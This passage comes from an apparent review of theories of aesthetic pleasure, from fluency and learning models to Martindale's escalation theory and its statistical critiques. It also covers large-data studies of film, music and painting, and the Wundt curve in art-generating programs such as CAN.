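Novelty and typicality can together produce an inverted U without any effect of arousal. For example, if liking for a kettle is the sum of its novelty and typicality scores, small changes to the design might reduce typicality only slightly, while large ones eliminate it. If typicality is 10, 7.5 and 0 at novelty scores of 0, 5 and 10, liking is 10, 12.5 and 10, with a peak in the middle. Such a peak is therefore no evidence that very strange kettles are too arousing, because people may like them less for no longer looking like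 kettles.

This account describes the balance between typicality and novelty but doesn't explain why people want both. *The joint effect of typicality and novelty on aesthetic pleasure* proposes that typical products satisfy a need for safety and novel ones a need to explore, so the balance should change when people feel at risk. Designers, and anyone else who works for approval, would then have to adjust their work as their audience's sense of risk changed. People who rate language models' answers also show a bias toward typical text.

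### Ease that feels good

People may like typical things because such things are easy to process. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) proposed that aesthetic pleasure comes mainly from processing fluency, the ease with which people perceive and understand a thing. Symmetry, strong contrast between a figure and its background, typicality and previous exposure all make perception easier. This ease feels mildly good, and people judging a picture's beauty rely on that feeling and attribute it to the picture.

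Fluency theory explains why exposure can raise liking. A song is easier to follow on the third hearing than on the first, and the listener mistakes this ease for a quality of the song. Unlike in Berlyne's theory, even a simple song can become better liked with repetition, which agrees with the recent experiments in which liking rose for both simple and complex music.

The best evidence comes from experiments that change how easily people process a picture without changing the picture. In 1998 Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz showed people degraded drawings of everyday objects, each just after briefly showing them an outline. People found a drawing prettier when the outline matched it. According to *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation*, many experiments support a causal link between ease of perception and liking.

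Ease of processing may also be partly physical. *Less is more* (2025) reports that people like images less when the visual system uses more energy to process them, which could account for the falling side of Wundt's curve. But if energy use alone determined liking, people would like a blank wall most. Activity in brain regions involved in thinking about oneself rose with liking, so the researchers suggest that some added complexity may make an image more relevant to the viewer. If so, the rising side of the curve would have a different cause from the falling side.

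Fluency theory holds that people like what is easy to process, so it has trouble explaining why they don't find a blank wall beautiful. Graf and Landwehr point out that it also does not explain why people are sometimes attracted to things that are hard to process, such as novel ones. Reber and colleagues explained the blank wall by how people interpret their own feelings of ease. Someone looking at a plain square can tell that it is easy to see because it is plain, and so does not count the ease as beauty. If a more intricate pattern turns out to be easier to process than it looked, the viewer cannot tell where the ease came from and attributes it to the pattern. Very intricate patterns are not easy to process at all, so liking peaks at moderate complexity.

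If this answer is right, people who have no time to work out why a pattern is easy to process should like the plainest patterns best. Berlyne's experiment with half-second glimpses does not settle whether they do, because his participants may have made their choices out of curiosity rather than liking.

Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman (2024) extend the theory further in *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, arguing that ease depends on what people expect to perceive, that people also have expectations about ease itself, and that they can value difficulty when they want to understand something. For example, a mathematician may enjoy a proof because it is hard. These claims are plausible, but a theory in which both ease and difficulty can please will fit any result unless researchers measure people's expectations and goals before asking what they like.

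In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Fluency-Based Aesthetics*, Graf and Landwehr distinguish pleasure from interest in their pleasure-interest model. The immediate reaction depends on the object, which gives pleasure if it is easy to process and displeasure if it is not. The viewer may stop there, but one who wants mental stimulation, or who sees that the object has more to offer, goes on to think about it. The result is interest if the viewer makes sense of something that was difficult at first, boredom if there was nothing to work out, and confusion if the viewer tries to make sense of it and fails.

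Someone who glances at a crowded abstract painting may therefore dislike it but find it absorbing after looking for ten minutes. The model fits Berlyne's finding that interest and pleasure differ, and it may explain why Marin and colleagues got different curves for pleasantness and liking. In this model, novelty tends to lower immediate pleasure but can raise interest, so its effect on liking depends on whether people stop to think.

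### Pleasure from learning

The pleasure-interest model treats success in making sense of something as rewarding, and another family of theories quantifies that success. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early version, which he summarized in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). In his theory, observers find data simple if they can store it in a short description, given what they already know. Beauty depends on how short the description is, and interest on how fast it is getting shorter.

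Suppose a listener's memory needs 100 units of information to store a tune after one hearing, 60 after two, 50 after three and 48 after four. The number falls by 40, then 10, then 2, so the tune becomes less interesting with each hearing even as it becomes simpler and, in Schmidhuber's sense, more beautiful. A recording of random noise might need 900 units every time. Because that number never falls, the noise is boring from the start, although every second of it is new.

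This would explain why Nicki's students preferred the medium grid. A viewer can learn the layout of 36 squares but is unlikely to learn the positions of hundreds of tiny black squares. On this view, interest depends on how much a person can still learn from something, and the amount of information it contains is a poor guide to that.

Brielmann and Dayan (2022), in *A Computational Model of Aesthetic Value*, combine ease and learning in one equation. They assume that the brain is trying to perceive and predict the world well, and that aesthetic value tracks its success:

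A = w₁r + w₂ΔV

Here A is the aesthetic value of an experience. The immediate reward r measures how well the experience fits the observer's present model of the world, so it represents processing fluency. V measures how well that model fits what the observer expects to encounter in the future, and ΔV is the change in V that the experience causes. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much a person values ease (r) and learning (ΔV), respectively.

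In a talk, *A computational model of aesthetic value*, Brielmann and Dayan (2021) define the parts of the theory precisely. They describe each stimulus by its position on a set of features, and the observer's model as a probability distribution around an average position. The reward r is the logarithm of the stimulus's probability under this distribution. After each encounter, the average moves some way toward the stimulus. V is the average reward the observer can expect in future. It falls as the observer's model departs from the distribution of stimuli they expect to meet, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this mismatch.

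With a single feature, such as how dissonant a tune is, and bell curves with a spread of 1, the definitions reduce to:

r = k − (s − m)²/2

V = K − (T − m)²/2

new m = m + a(s − m)

Here s is the dissonance of the tune, m the average dissonance in the listener's model, and T the average the listener expects from future music. The learning rate a says how far m moves toward s at each hearing, and k and K are constants. Take a listener used to very gentle music, with m = 0, who expects to hear music with an average dissonance of T = 5. The tune has s = 4. Let the listener learn quickly, with a = 0.5, set both weights to 1 and, for simplicity, let both constants be zero:

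| Hearing | Listener's average, m | Immediate reward, r | Gain from learning, ΔV | Aesthetic value, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −8.00 | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2 | −2.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 3.5 | −0.13 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 3.75 | −0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

On first hearing, the tune is hard to follow, but the listener learns a great deal from it. On the second, it is much easier to follow and the listener still learns something, so liking rises. After that, the gain from learning shrinks faster than ease improves, and liking declines. The zero point is arbitrary, so the listener need not be indifferent at the end. A fully familiar tune stays easy to follow, so people have a reason to return to old favourites even when they have nothing left to learn from them.

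The decline depends on what the listener expects from the future. If T were 4, the dissonance of the tune, the values would rise at every hearing, from −2 to −0.5 to −0.13 and so on. Whether people get bored in this model therefore depends on T. No experimenter can observe T directly, so someone who can choose it after seeing the ratings can explain either a rise or a decline.

The same equation produces an inverted U for novelty. Let this listener, still at m = 0 and with T = 5, hear one of several tunes for the first time:

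| Dissonance of the tune, s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic value, A | 0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0 | −3.1 |

Liking peaks at 2 and then falls below its starting point, even though the model has no aversion system. The peak moves as the listener learns. Once m has reached 2, the most liked tune is at 3.2, which resembles Dember and Earl's idea that people prefer things slightly beyond what they are used to. However, the peak cannot pass T. Brielmann and Dayan assume that the expected future stays the same. If it shifted as people heard stranger music, the peak could keep moving, and taste could escalate much as Martindale described.

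### Evidence for learning

Brielmann and Dayan's model can reproduce the group averages from an earlier experiment on how prolonged exposure changes the appeal of patterns that vary in symmetry and complexity, but fitting averages is a weak test of a model with this many adjustable quantities. Individual ratings provide better evidence. Fifty-nine people rated 55 pictures of dogs that a computer had made by blending images, and the researchers used an image-recognition network to describe each picture's features. The median correlation between the model's values and a participant's ratings was 0.65, so the model accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation in a typical participant's ratings.

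In the project's final report, *Developing a comprehensive model of aesthetic choice* (German Research Foundation [DFG], 2023), Brielmann adds that a simple version of the model predicted a participant's ratings better than other participants' ratings did. The model also worked best when given the pictures in the order the participant had seen them, and it did not hold for random orders. The effect of order is the most persuasive result, because a model given a random order has just as many quantities to adjust, so what people had just seen evidently changed what they liked.

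That effect may be limited to similar things. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, found that the order of the pictures did not affect how much people's beauty ratings varied when the pictures showed different kinds of things. Seeing many dogs may change how someone feels about the next dog without changing how they feel about a sunset. That would strengthen the objection to Martindale that a plain style can refresh an audience tired of ornate ones.

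Other experiments separate learning from ease more directly. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* (Starr, 2023) describes a study of chord sequences from popular songs in which listeners found an unexpected chord highly pleasurable when they had been confident about what would come next. An unexpected chord is harder to process, so under simple fluency theory it should give less pleasure. But listeners learn much more from an unexpected chord when they were confident about what would come next than when they had no idea what to expect.

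*Beauty and Uncertainty as Transformative Factors* reviews experiments with Mooney images, which are photographs reduced to black and white blotches so that the subject is hard to spot. People liked an image more after they suddenly recognised what it showed. Fluency and learning accounts can both explain this result, because the image has become easier to see and the viewer has just learned something. Showing the image again later would distinguish the two accounts. Fluency theory predicts that people will still like the image because it is still easy to see, whereas the pleasure of discovery should be gone.

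Differences in taste also fit a theory based on experience. Starr cites an analysis in which the shared part of the consistent variation in people's ratings was 66 per cent for faces, 29 per cent for natural landscapes and only 8 per cent for artworks. The rest was individual. Everybody sees faces every day, but the art people grow up with varies, from icons to comic books. Typicality and fluency also depend on what people have seen, so these results do not favour learning over either of them.

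Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors take the idea of prediction further and reinterpret the effect of exposure as learning. The predictive-processing theory they discuss has no separate system of rewards, so value has to come from prediction itself. Brielmann and Dayan take the more conventional approach of treating aesthetic value as a reward like food or money, which lets them use the mathematics that describes how animals and people learn from rewards.

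As Starr notes, they designed their model for sensory pleasures, and it does not account for theme, character or plot. This limit matters for art history because Martindale's strongest historical evidence comes from poetry. A reader moved by an elegy learns very little about its average word length, and nobody has yet shown which features of a poem the equation would need.

### Arousal potential as information

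Fluency and learning theories give up Berlyne's total, but Yanagisawa (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Free Energy as Emotion Potential*, tries to save it by giving it an exact definition. He treats arousal potential as the information that the brain has to process after perceiving something, which he calls free energy:

φ = −log p(x) = G + U

Here x is what the senses receive and p(x) is the probability the observer gave it beforehand, so φ is large when x is improbable. The information gain G stands for novelty and measures how far x shifts the observer's beliefs about its cause. U stands for complexity and measures how improbable x remains, on average, once the observer has worked out the cause.

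Suppose a viewer expects one outline in four to be a leaf. The next outline is unmistakably a leaf, with an intricate edge found on only one leaf in eight. Its probability was 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, so it carries 5 bits of information. The novelty is the log₂ 4 = 2 bits from learning that it is a leaf, and the complexity is the log₂ 8 = 3 bits from its unusual edge. These add up to the full 5 bits, so Berlyne's claim that the sources of arousal potential form a single total follows from the definition.

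To test the idea, Yanagisawa showed 20 university students the outlines of 48 butterflies, which varied in complexity and familiarity. The students rated each outline on nine-point scales from familiar to unfamiliar, simple to complex and ugly to beautiful. He averaged the scores for each butterfly and plotted beauty against the sum of novelty and complexity. An inverted U accounted for 58.3 per cent of the variation in beauty, while a straight line accounted for 0.4 per cent.

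That is a much closer fit than the curves for piano music and chairs, but it supports less of the theory than it seems to. Yanagisawa did not report whether the sum predicted beauty better than novelty or complexity alone. He also did not test whether people prefer simpler outlines when the outlines are less familiar. Martindale's experiments had generally failed to find this trade-off. The position of the peak is also unclear. The published equation, beauty = −0.25x² + 1.83x + 2.75, peaks at about 3.7, while a bell-shaped curve fitted to the same data peaks at around 5.

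Yanagisawa defines the horizontal axis mathematically but takes the inverted U itself from Berlyne as an assumption. The formula therefore leaves open the main question of why 5 bits should please someone and 10 bits should not. Brielmann and Dayan's equation explains this better, because its curve follows from the balance between ease and learning.

These accounts can agree about a first encounter and still disagree about the twentieth:

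| Account | Liking as novelty rises | Liking as exposure accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality alone | Falls | Rises if exposure makes the item seem more typical |
| Typicality and novelty together | Rises while the item stays typical, then falls | Depends on whether typicality gains more than novelty loses |
| Processing fluency | Mostly falls, unless the item is easier than expected | Rises, until people put the ease down to repetition |
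| Pleasure-interest model | Immediate pleasure falls, but interest can rise | Pleasure rises and interest fades |
| Compression progress | Interest is highest where there is most left to learn | Interest fades as learning stops |
| Brielmann and Dayan's model | Can rise and then fall | Can rise steadily, or rise and then fall |
| Yanagisawa's free energy | Rises to a peak, then falls | Rises for items above the peak and falls for items below it |

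## Have the arts escalated? Reanalysis and new data since 1990

No experiment can follow an audience for several centuries, so psychologists long relied on Martindale's counts and ratings for evidence on that scale. He concluded from them that arousal potential rises steadily, while primordial content rises and falls in waves, with each decline starting when a new style begins. Since 1990, a statistician has disputed his evidence for the waves, and other researchers have tracked novelty and complexity through much larger collections of films, songs and paintings.

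### Waves in random numbers

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in the blog post *In which Dunning-Krueger meets Slutsky-Yule, and they make music together*, repeated one analysis from *The Clockwork Muse*. Martindale had traced the primordial content of Beethoven's music from 1795 to 1826. He averaged each year's score with the score for the year before, a procedure known as smoothing, and fitted this equation to the results:

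P(t) = −1.59 + 0.23t − 0.01t² + 0.58P(t − 1) − 0.55P(t − 2)

Here P(t) is the smoothed score in year t, and the terms in t and t² trace a slow arch across Beethoven's career. A high score in one year tends to raise the next year's score (the 0.58 coefficient) and lower the score the year after that (the −0.55). Together these effects produce waves about five and a half years long. The equation accounted for 50 per cent of the variation, and Martindale thought the turning points broadly matched the changes of style critics hear in Beethoven.

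Shalizi put random numbers in place of the Beethoven scores, one for each year and each unrelated to the others. He smoothed them as Martindale had and fitted the same kind of equation:

P(t) = −0.61 + 0.15t − 0.004t² + 0.63P(t − 1) − 0.51P(t − 2)

This accounted for 45 per cent of the variation, and its waves were also about five and a half years long. He then repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The median share of variation accounted for was 43 per cent, and in 28 per cent of the runs, random numbers fitted the equation more closely than Beethoven's music had in Martindale's analysis.

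The waves come from the smoothing. The smoothed score for 1805 averages 1804 and 1805, and the one for 1806 averages 1805 and 1806, so an unusual 1805 raises or lowers both. For random numbers, neighbouring smoothed scores have a correlation of 0.5, while scores two years apart share no year and have a correlation of zero.

Martindale knew that smoothing creates correlations, but he argued in the book that these are positive and shrink as the gap between years grows. Because his equation contained a negative number, he concluded that the pattern had to be in the music already. According to Shalizi, he had confused two quantities. An autocorrelation measures how strongly scores a given number of years apart are correlated. An autoregressive coefficient, such as the −0.55, measures what an earlier score adds to a prediction that already uses the other scores in the equation. This coefficient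 can be negative even when the autocorrelation is zero.

Suppose each year's smoothed score is the average of that year's score and the previous year's, and someone wants to predict the smoothed score for 1807. The smoothed score for 1806 is high, so either 1805 or 1806 must have been a high year. If the smoothed score for 1805 is also high, the high year was probably 1805, which leaves less reason to think that 1806 was high. A high smoothed score for 1805 therefore lowers the forecast for 1807, even though nothing about 1805 affected 1807.

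The size of the effect follows from the two correlations. If a and b are the coefficients for one and two years back, the best predictions for smoothed random numbers satisfy:

a + 0.5b = 0.5

0.5a + b = 0

The solution is a = 2/3 and b = −1/3, which accounts for a third of the variation in a long series. A short series and a fitted arch raise that share and tend to make b more negative, bringing the result closer to Martindale's. Statisticians have known about this since the early twentieth century and call it the Yule–Slutsky effect.

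### How far the criticism reaches

Shalizi says the errors in the Beethoven analysis are typical of the whole book, but he reran only that analysis. The Yule–Slutsky effect does not explain the waves in British poetry. Martindale used separate 20-year periods for the poetry, with no poet appearing in more than one, and he mentions no moving average. Smoothing would also have produced a clearly positive coefficient for the preceding period, but he found no statistically significant one.

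The poetry result has a different weakness. It depends on a coefficient of −0.48 for the score two periods earlier, in a series of only 23 periods. In 23 random numbers, the correlation at any one gap would lie outside ±0.42 about one time in twenty. Martindale examined gaps of one to ten periods, which raises the probability of at least one correlation that large to about 40 per cent. A gap of two periods also gave the best prediction for British and German music, which makes luck less likely. But his equation for French music used all five preceding periods, and the one for Italian painting used gaps of one and three. His theory does not predict how long a style should last, so he could choose whichever gap fitted best.

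Shalizi's demonstration does not undermine Martindale's finding that arousal potential rose steadily in British poetry. Averaging neighbouring scores does not create an upward trend, and Martindale tested for the rise using the scores of 109 individual poets.

The statistical test for the rise also has a problem, because it treats the poets as independent even though poets learn from earlier poets. If each generation starts where the last one stopped and then moves a little in a random direction, poetry can drift far from its origin, and a straight line may fit the path well even though nothing is causing a steady rise. Rises in the music of several countries count against this explanation, but less than they would if the composers had never heard each other's work.

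Kozbelt does not mention Shalizi's criticism in his 2021 defence of the theory. He considers Martindale's work unmatched in its range and rigour, regrets that researchers neglect it, and wants them to test it again with big data. His main argument is that if culture alone shaped art, styles would come and go with no long-term direction, whereas habituation and other inherited features of the mind should push every tradition along a similar path. A long-term trend would therefore be evidence of a biological cause.

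This inference is premature, because cultural change can also produce a long-term trend. Oil paint, the piano and the printing press each gave artists possibilities that later generations kept and added to. A rise in complexity after such inventions would not show that people had habituated to simpler works.

Kozbelt is more persuasive when he separates arousal potential from greatness. Giorgio Vasari's sixteenth-century history of Italian art describes painting as improving from Giotto, around 1300, to Michelangelo and then declining. Under Martindale's theory, arousal potential should have kept rising after Michelangelo. Kozbelt asks whether Giotto, whom later painters surpassed in realism and other respects, remains famous because of his place in the story or because of something in the paintings. If people still enjoy the paintings themselves, seven centuries of familiarity have not eliminated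 their appeal.

### Painters who were happy to copy

Shalizi also raises a historical objection, taken from Joseph Levenson's *Confucian China and Its Modern Fate*. Levenson argued that Chinese painting had used up its possibilities well before the middle of the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), at least by the standards historians apply to European styles. Yet painters kept to the old values for generations and did not worry about imitation. In 1692 Wang Hui wrote on one of his landscapes that it was a copy of a copy of a Song dynasty work, which was by then at least four centuries old. The flower painter Yun Shouping wrote on his pictures that he had modelled them on those of an eleventh-century artist, and a Qing writer praised him for it.

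Martindale could answer that few people saw the paintings. Owners kept scrolls rolled up and brought them out only occasionally, so the public had little chance to tire of them. He explains the slow pace of Egyptian tomb painting this way, but the explanation works less well here, because painters who copied Song works must have studied them closely. His other main condition, autonomy, makes the problem worse. Levenson describes an art of virtuosi and connoisseurs, and the theory predicts that art made for such a circle changes fastest.

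Martindale also wrote that the role of an artist almost always calls for new work, and that people usually don't regard someone who makes exact copies as an artist. Applying this to Wang Hui would remove the counterexample by definition. Martindale also cites experiments in which each person copied the previous person's design or retold their story, and changes appeared even when everyone was trying to be exact. Some versions became more complex and others simpler, but most often a few details grew at the expense of the rest. Qing copies no doubt differed from the Song originals, but errors of this kind would not make each generation's work more arousing than the last.

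Another of Shalizi's examples fits the theory much better. The historian Marshall Hodgson described how Arabic critics of the ninth century came to treat the old desert ode as the model for serious verse. Audiences still wanted novelty, which poets bound to the old forms could supply only through more far-fetched similes and more obscure learning. Al-Mutanabbi (915–965) took this as far as it could go without becoming absurd, and many of his successors went too far. Shalizi accepts that such a mechanism may operate in some places but objects to making it a universal law.

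The Chinese and Arabic traditions both revered old models, but only the Arabic audiences insisted on novelty. Levenson concluded that an art form is exhausted when its practitioners think it is, and that circumstances outside art change their minds. Martindale regarded habituation as a universal property of nervous tissue. If he was right, Chinese viewers habituated as well as Arabic readers, and something else must explain why only the readers' boredom changed the art.

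### Seventy years of film plots

Film is a useful test because the dates are exact and the collections are nearly complete. Sreenivasan (2013), in *Quantitative analysis of the evolution of novelty in cinema through crowdsourced keywords*, used the keywords that visitors to the Internet Movie Database attach to films, such as "murder", "coffee-shop" or "father-son-relationship". He concentrated on American feature films released from 1929 to 1998, of which 21,583 had at least one keyword. He gave each keyword in a film a score:

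novelty = log(1/p) / log N

Here N is the number of films released so far, including the new one, and p is the share of them with that keyword. A film's novelty is the average score of its keywords. Suppose the thousandth film has two keywords. One appears in 100 of the thousand films, so p is 1/10 and the score is 1/3. The other has never appeared before, so p is 1/1000 and the score is 1, the highest possible. The film's novelty is 0.67.

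The typical film became slightly less novel between 1929 and 1945. Sreenivasan suggests that studios had little reason to take risks, because they sold films to cinemas in blocks and could count on having them shown. Novelty rose in the mid-1960s, when a new generation of directors changed Hollywood's themes and style, and action films became much more novel in the decade of the first James Bond films. But there was no sustained rise overall, and the most common score in every decade was between 0.53 and 0.63.

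Whether this counts against escalation depends on the division by log N, which Sreenivasan included so that early and late films would have the same maximum score. Because of this division, a keyword has to be rarer to earn the same score later on. To score 0.58, it must appear in about one film in 55 when there are 1,000 films, and in about one in 310 when there are 20,000. Scores can therefore stay steady while plots use increasingly rare elements. The keywords also come from internet users, who may describe a film from 1935 less fully than one they saw in the cinema.

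Sreenivasan also compared novelty with inflation-adjusted box-office revenue, measuring each film only against those released in the previous six months, since audiences have recent films in mind. Average revenue rose with novelty up to a score of about 0.8 and then fell, much like the Wundt curve, but so few films scored above 0.8 that he did not rely on the fall. When he scored pairs of keywords instead, revenue rose with novelty without falling. The relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. If it were linear, novelty would account for about 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in revenue.

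Revenue is also a flawed measure of pleasure, because people pay before they see the film. Fan fiction, stories that amateurs write about characters from existing books and shows, shows the difference between choosing a work and enjoying it more clearly. In *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online*, Jing, DeDeo and colleagues (2019) tested the idea that the most successful works balance novelty and convention. They found nearly the reverse of an inverted U. Success fell as stories became more novel, then rose slightly at the far end because of a few outliers. When the work appeared in a journal, Ars Technica's *Fanfic study challenges leading cultural evolution theory* (2025) reported that readers consistently chose the familiar but enjoyed themselves more when they tried something new.

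The people who try unusual stories may be those who like them, so the result does not prove that other readers would enjoy them too. Fan fiction is also an extreme case, since readers come to it for characters they already love. Still, the result reveals a gap in Martindale's theory, which assumes that people choose the works that please them most. If readers choose familiar stories but would enjoy unfamiliar ones more, a writer who wants more readers has a reason to repeat what others have done.

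### Chords that used to be rare

The clearest recent evidence of a rise comes from popular music. Miles, Rosen and colleagues (2021), in *What to Expect When the Unexpected Becomes Expected*, analysed the chords of 545 songs from the American Billboard charts of 1958 to 1991 and another 6,051 from 2000 to 2019. They defined a chord's surprise as −log₂ p, where p is the chord's share of all chords in the earliest part of each collection, 1958 to 1975 or 2000 to 2004. This value stayed fixed even if the chord later became more common. They compared the most successful quarter of the songs with the least successful quarter.

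| Change in bits per year | Most successful quarter | Least successful quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprise, 1958–1991 | +0.096 | +0.032 |
| Average surprise, 2000–2019 | +0.0146 | +0.0046 |
| Variation between sections of a song, 1958–1991 | +0.044 | +0.0166 |
| Variation between sections of a song, 2000–2019 | +0.0032 | +0.002 |

Surprise rose in every row, and faster among the hits. Effect sizes can't be compared between the two collections, because people labelled the older chords by hand in 348 varieties, while software sorted the newer ones into 24. The most successful quarter of songs in the older collection also contained 28.7 per cent of the chords that no earlier song there had used, compared with 19.8 per cent in the least successful quarter.

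Miles and colleagues attribute the rise to the turnover of teenage listeners, an explanation they call the Inflationary-Surprise Hypothesis. Each group learns what to expect from the hits of its childhood, so a new song has to depart from those hits to surprise listeners, and the songs that succeed shape what the next group expects. The hypothesis is close to Martindale's theory, but it better answers the objection that boredom cannot pass between generations, because it only requires the young to grow up with the music that the previous group made popular.

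However, the fixed standard makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose that early songs use four chords, A, B, C and D, in the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their average surprise is 1.75 bits. If later songs use the same chords in the proportions 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, their average surprise by the early standard is 2.63 bits. Yet the later music is just as predictable to someone who grew up with it, because the same proportions have moved to different chords. Songs that used only chord D would score 3 bits by the early standard, even though their chords would be completely predictable.

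One way to tell escalation from a change of fashion would be to score the early songs by the chords of the later ones. In the example, the early songs also get 2.63 bits, because each period's chords are equally unusual by the standards of the other. If harmony had escalated, modern listeners should find the old songs plain. Miles and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Another reason for caution is that all five researchers worked for Secret Chord Laboratories, which funded the study, and used its proprietary algorithms. One of their published probabilities is also hard to believe. They compared how fast the variation between sections rose in the most and least successful quarters of the older songs (272 songs in all) and reported a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ for so large a difference. In most of the same songs, the difference in average variation was significant only at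 the usual 5 per cent level.

Even on Miles and colleagues' own measure, surprise in the hits levelled off, at around 6 bits in the older collection and 3.2 in the newer one. They suggest that listeners may tolerate only so much surprise, as the inverted U implies, but say they have too little data to test this. Chords are also only one part of a song, and a songwriter who chooses more surprising ones can simplify the tune or the words.

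### Painting turns back

The largest of the historical collections is evidence against a steady rise. *History of art paintings through the lens of entropy and complexity* (Sigaki, Perc and Ribeiro, 2018) analysed 137,364 images, mostly of paintings, from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. The works span about a thousand years and are by more than two thousand artists.

For each image they took every block of two by two pixels and noted the order of its four pixels by brightness. Four pixels can come in 24 different orders. The researchers measured disorder by how evenly an image uses them:

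H = −Σ p log p / log 24

Here p is the share of blocks with a given order, and the sum runs over all 24 orders. If every block has the same order, as in a canvas that shades evenly from one corner to the other, H is 0. If the image uses two orders equally often, H is 0.22. If it uses all 24 equally often, as random specks would, H is 1. The researchers also calculated statistical complexity, which is zero for both perfect order and complete randomness and positive for structured patterns in between.

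Paintings from the ninth to the seventeenth century were on average more orderly than those from the nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth. This agrees with Martindale, but after 1950 disorder fell quickly to below its level in the earliest period. It fell because Impressionists had blurred their outlines with small, loose brushstrokes, while minimalist and hard-edge painters of the later twentieth century filled large areas with flat colour and sharp borders.

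Statistical complexity moved the other way, falling as painting became more disorderly and rising again after 1950. Anyone who wanted to show that painting had become more complex could therefore use disorder as the measure up to 1950 and statistical complexity after that. Sigaki and colleagues also mention earlier studies of large collections, in which the roughness of paintings increased over the years and the variety of their colour contrasts grew suddenly after 1850.

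The turn toward order supports the objection that a plain style can refresh an audience tired of busy ones. A viewer in 1965 who had seen many drips and smears could be startled by a canvas with three flat stripes.

Martindale might have classed the reversal as one of his waves of primordial content. The art historian Heinrich Wölfflin contrasted linear painting, which has firm outlines, with painterly work, which has blurred ones. Martindale considered this contrast closely related to his own between logical and dreamlike thought, and Sigaki and colleagues say their measures partly capture Wölfflin's contrast. But disorder made only one large swing in about a thousand years, while the waves Martindale found in Italian painting lasted roughly 120 years. The measure also captures nothing larger than a few pixels, so a smoothly painted picture of a train coming out of a fireplace would score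 as orderly, however incongruous it looks.

### When one measure can offset another

No dataset published since 1990 shows a general rise in arousal potential. Some measures rise while others fall or stay level, so whether a given art seems to have escalated often depends on which measure a researcher picks. Martindale had accepted that rises in some measures could offset falls in others in neoclassical verse, arguing that poets of different periods get their effects in different ways.

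That is reasonable as psychology but makes the theory very hard to refute. Suppose that over a century the rarity of a tradition's words rises by 1 point and the irregularity of its rhythm falls by 3. With equal weights, the total falls. If rarity counts four times as much as rhythm, the total rises by 1. Whenever at least one measure has risen, some choice of weights makes the total rise. Even if every measure has fallen, a defender can point to something nobody has measured, as Martindale and Martindale did with the exotic settings of nineteenth-century American stories.

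Martindale also wrote that his predictions hold only while artists' autonomy and society's chronic level of arousal stay roughly constant, and that there must be cases where they have not and the trends are erratic. He measured neither in his historical studies, so any art that fails to escalate can be counted as a case in which one of them changed.

He also distinguished a weak version of the theory, in which the predicted trends occur along with many others, from a strong one, in which they account for most of the history of style. Painting since 1950 is hard to reconcile with the strong version. The weak version is still tenable, but it is so vague about the size of the predicted trends that almost any history is compatible with it.

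Researchers could make the theory testable by fixing the weights before looking at the history. They could play people songs that differ only in their chords, or only in their rhythm, and record how much each difference raises arousal. They could then use those results as weights to calculate a total for a century of songs. They would also need a separate measure of autonomy, such as the share of artists' income that comes from the general public. If the total fell while a tradition's autonomy and society's level of arousal held steady, Martindale's theory would be wrong about that tradition.

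## What the theories predict for generators trained on approval

Since about 2001, researchers have written the Wundt curve into programs that make pictures. To do this, they had to turn a loose psychological idea into exact rules, and small differences between the rules determine whether a program's output settles, drifts or escalates.

### Programs with the curve written in

Rob Saunders and John Gero of the University of Sydney built "curious design agents", programs that choose their own next actions. The agent in *A Curious Design Agent* (2001) explored patterns made by a simulated Spirograph, a drawing toy with toothed wheels. Such agents measure a pattern's novelty by comparing it with patterns they have already encountered, then use a Wundt curve to convert novelty into interest. A copy of the last pattern scores low on interest, as does a pattern unlike anything in memory, so the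 agent continues from patterns in between.

Such an agent has to keep changing what it draws, because every pattern it draws becomes familiar. But its patterns don't have to become more and more intricate. Novelty here is distance from the patterns in memory, and a plain pattern can be as distant as an intricate one. After many intricate rosettes, the agent may draw a simple oval.

*The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001), whose title refers to Martindale's book, put many of these agents together. Each agent scored artworks for interest, sent its highest-scoring ones to other agents and rewarded agents that found interesting works. The experiments varied how much novelty the agents sought and tracked the effects on the artworks and on the agents' social organisation. Saunders's doctoral thesis, *Curious Design Agents and Artificial Creativity*, used a similar society to study how agents come to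 agree on who and what is creative. In Martindale's terms, these art worlds are extremely autonomous, because their only audience is other makers.

*CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an art generator based on the theories of Berlyne and Martindale. It builds on a generative adversarial network, two programs trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real paintings. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, so it learns to imitate existing art. Elgammal and colleagues wanted it to raise arousal potential slightly, as artists do in Martindale's theory.

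Their Creative Adversarial Network keeps the pressure to pass as art and adds a pressure to avoid known styles. The discriminator learned 25 styles, from the Early Renaissance to Minimalism, from 75,753 paintings on WikiArt. The generator then pays a penalty when an image clearly belongs to one of them:

penalty = −Σ [(1/K) log pₖ + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − pₖ)]

Here K is the number of styles, and pₖ is the probability the discriminator gives to style k. With two styles, the penalty is lowest, at 1.39, when the discriminator gives each a probability of 50 per cent. It rises to 2.41 when one style gets 90 per cent and to 4.62 when one gets 99 per cent. The two pressures represent the two sides of the Wundt curve, since the generator is penalised both for copying a style and for making something that doesn't look like art.

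In one experiment, people recruited online rated images from 1 to 5 and guessed whether an artist or a computer had made them. Each image got ten responses:

| Images | Liking | Novelty | Complexity | Attributed to an artist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Adversarial Network | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.34 | 75% |
| Ordinary adversarial network | 3.23 | 3.08 | 3.18 | 65% |
| Abstract Expressionist paintings | 3.38 | 3.03 | 2.90 | 85% |
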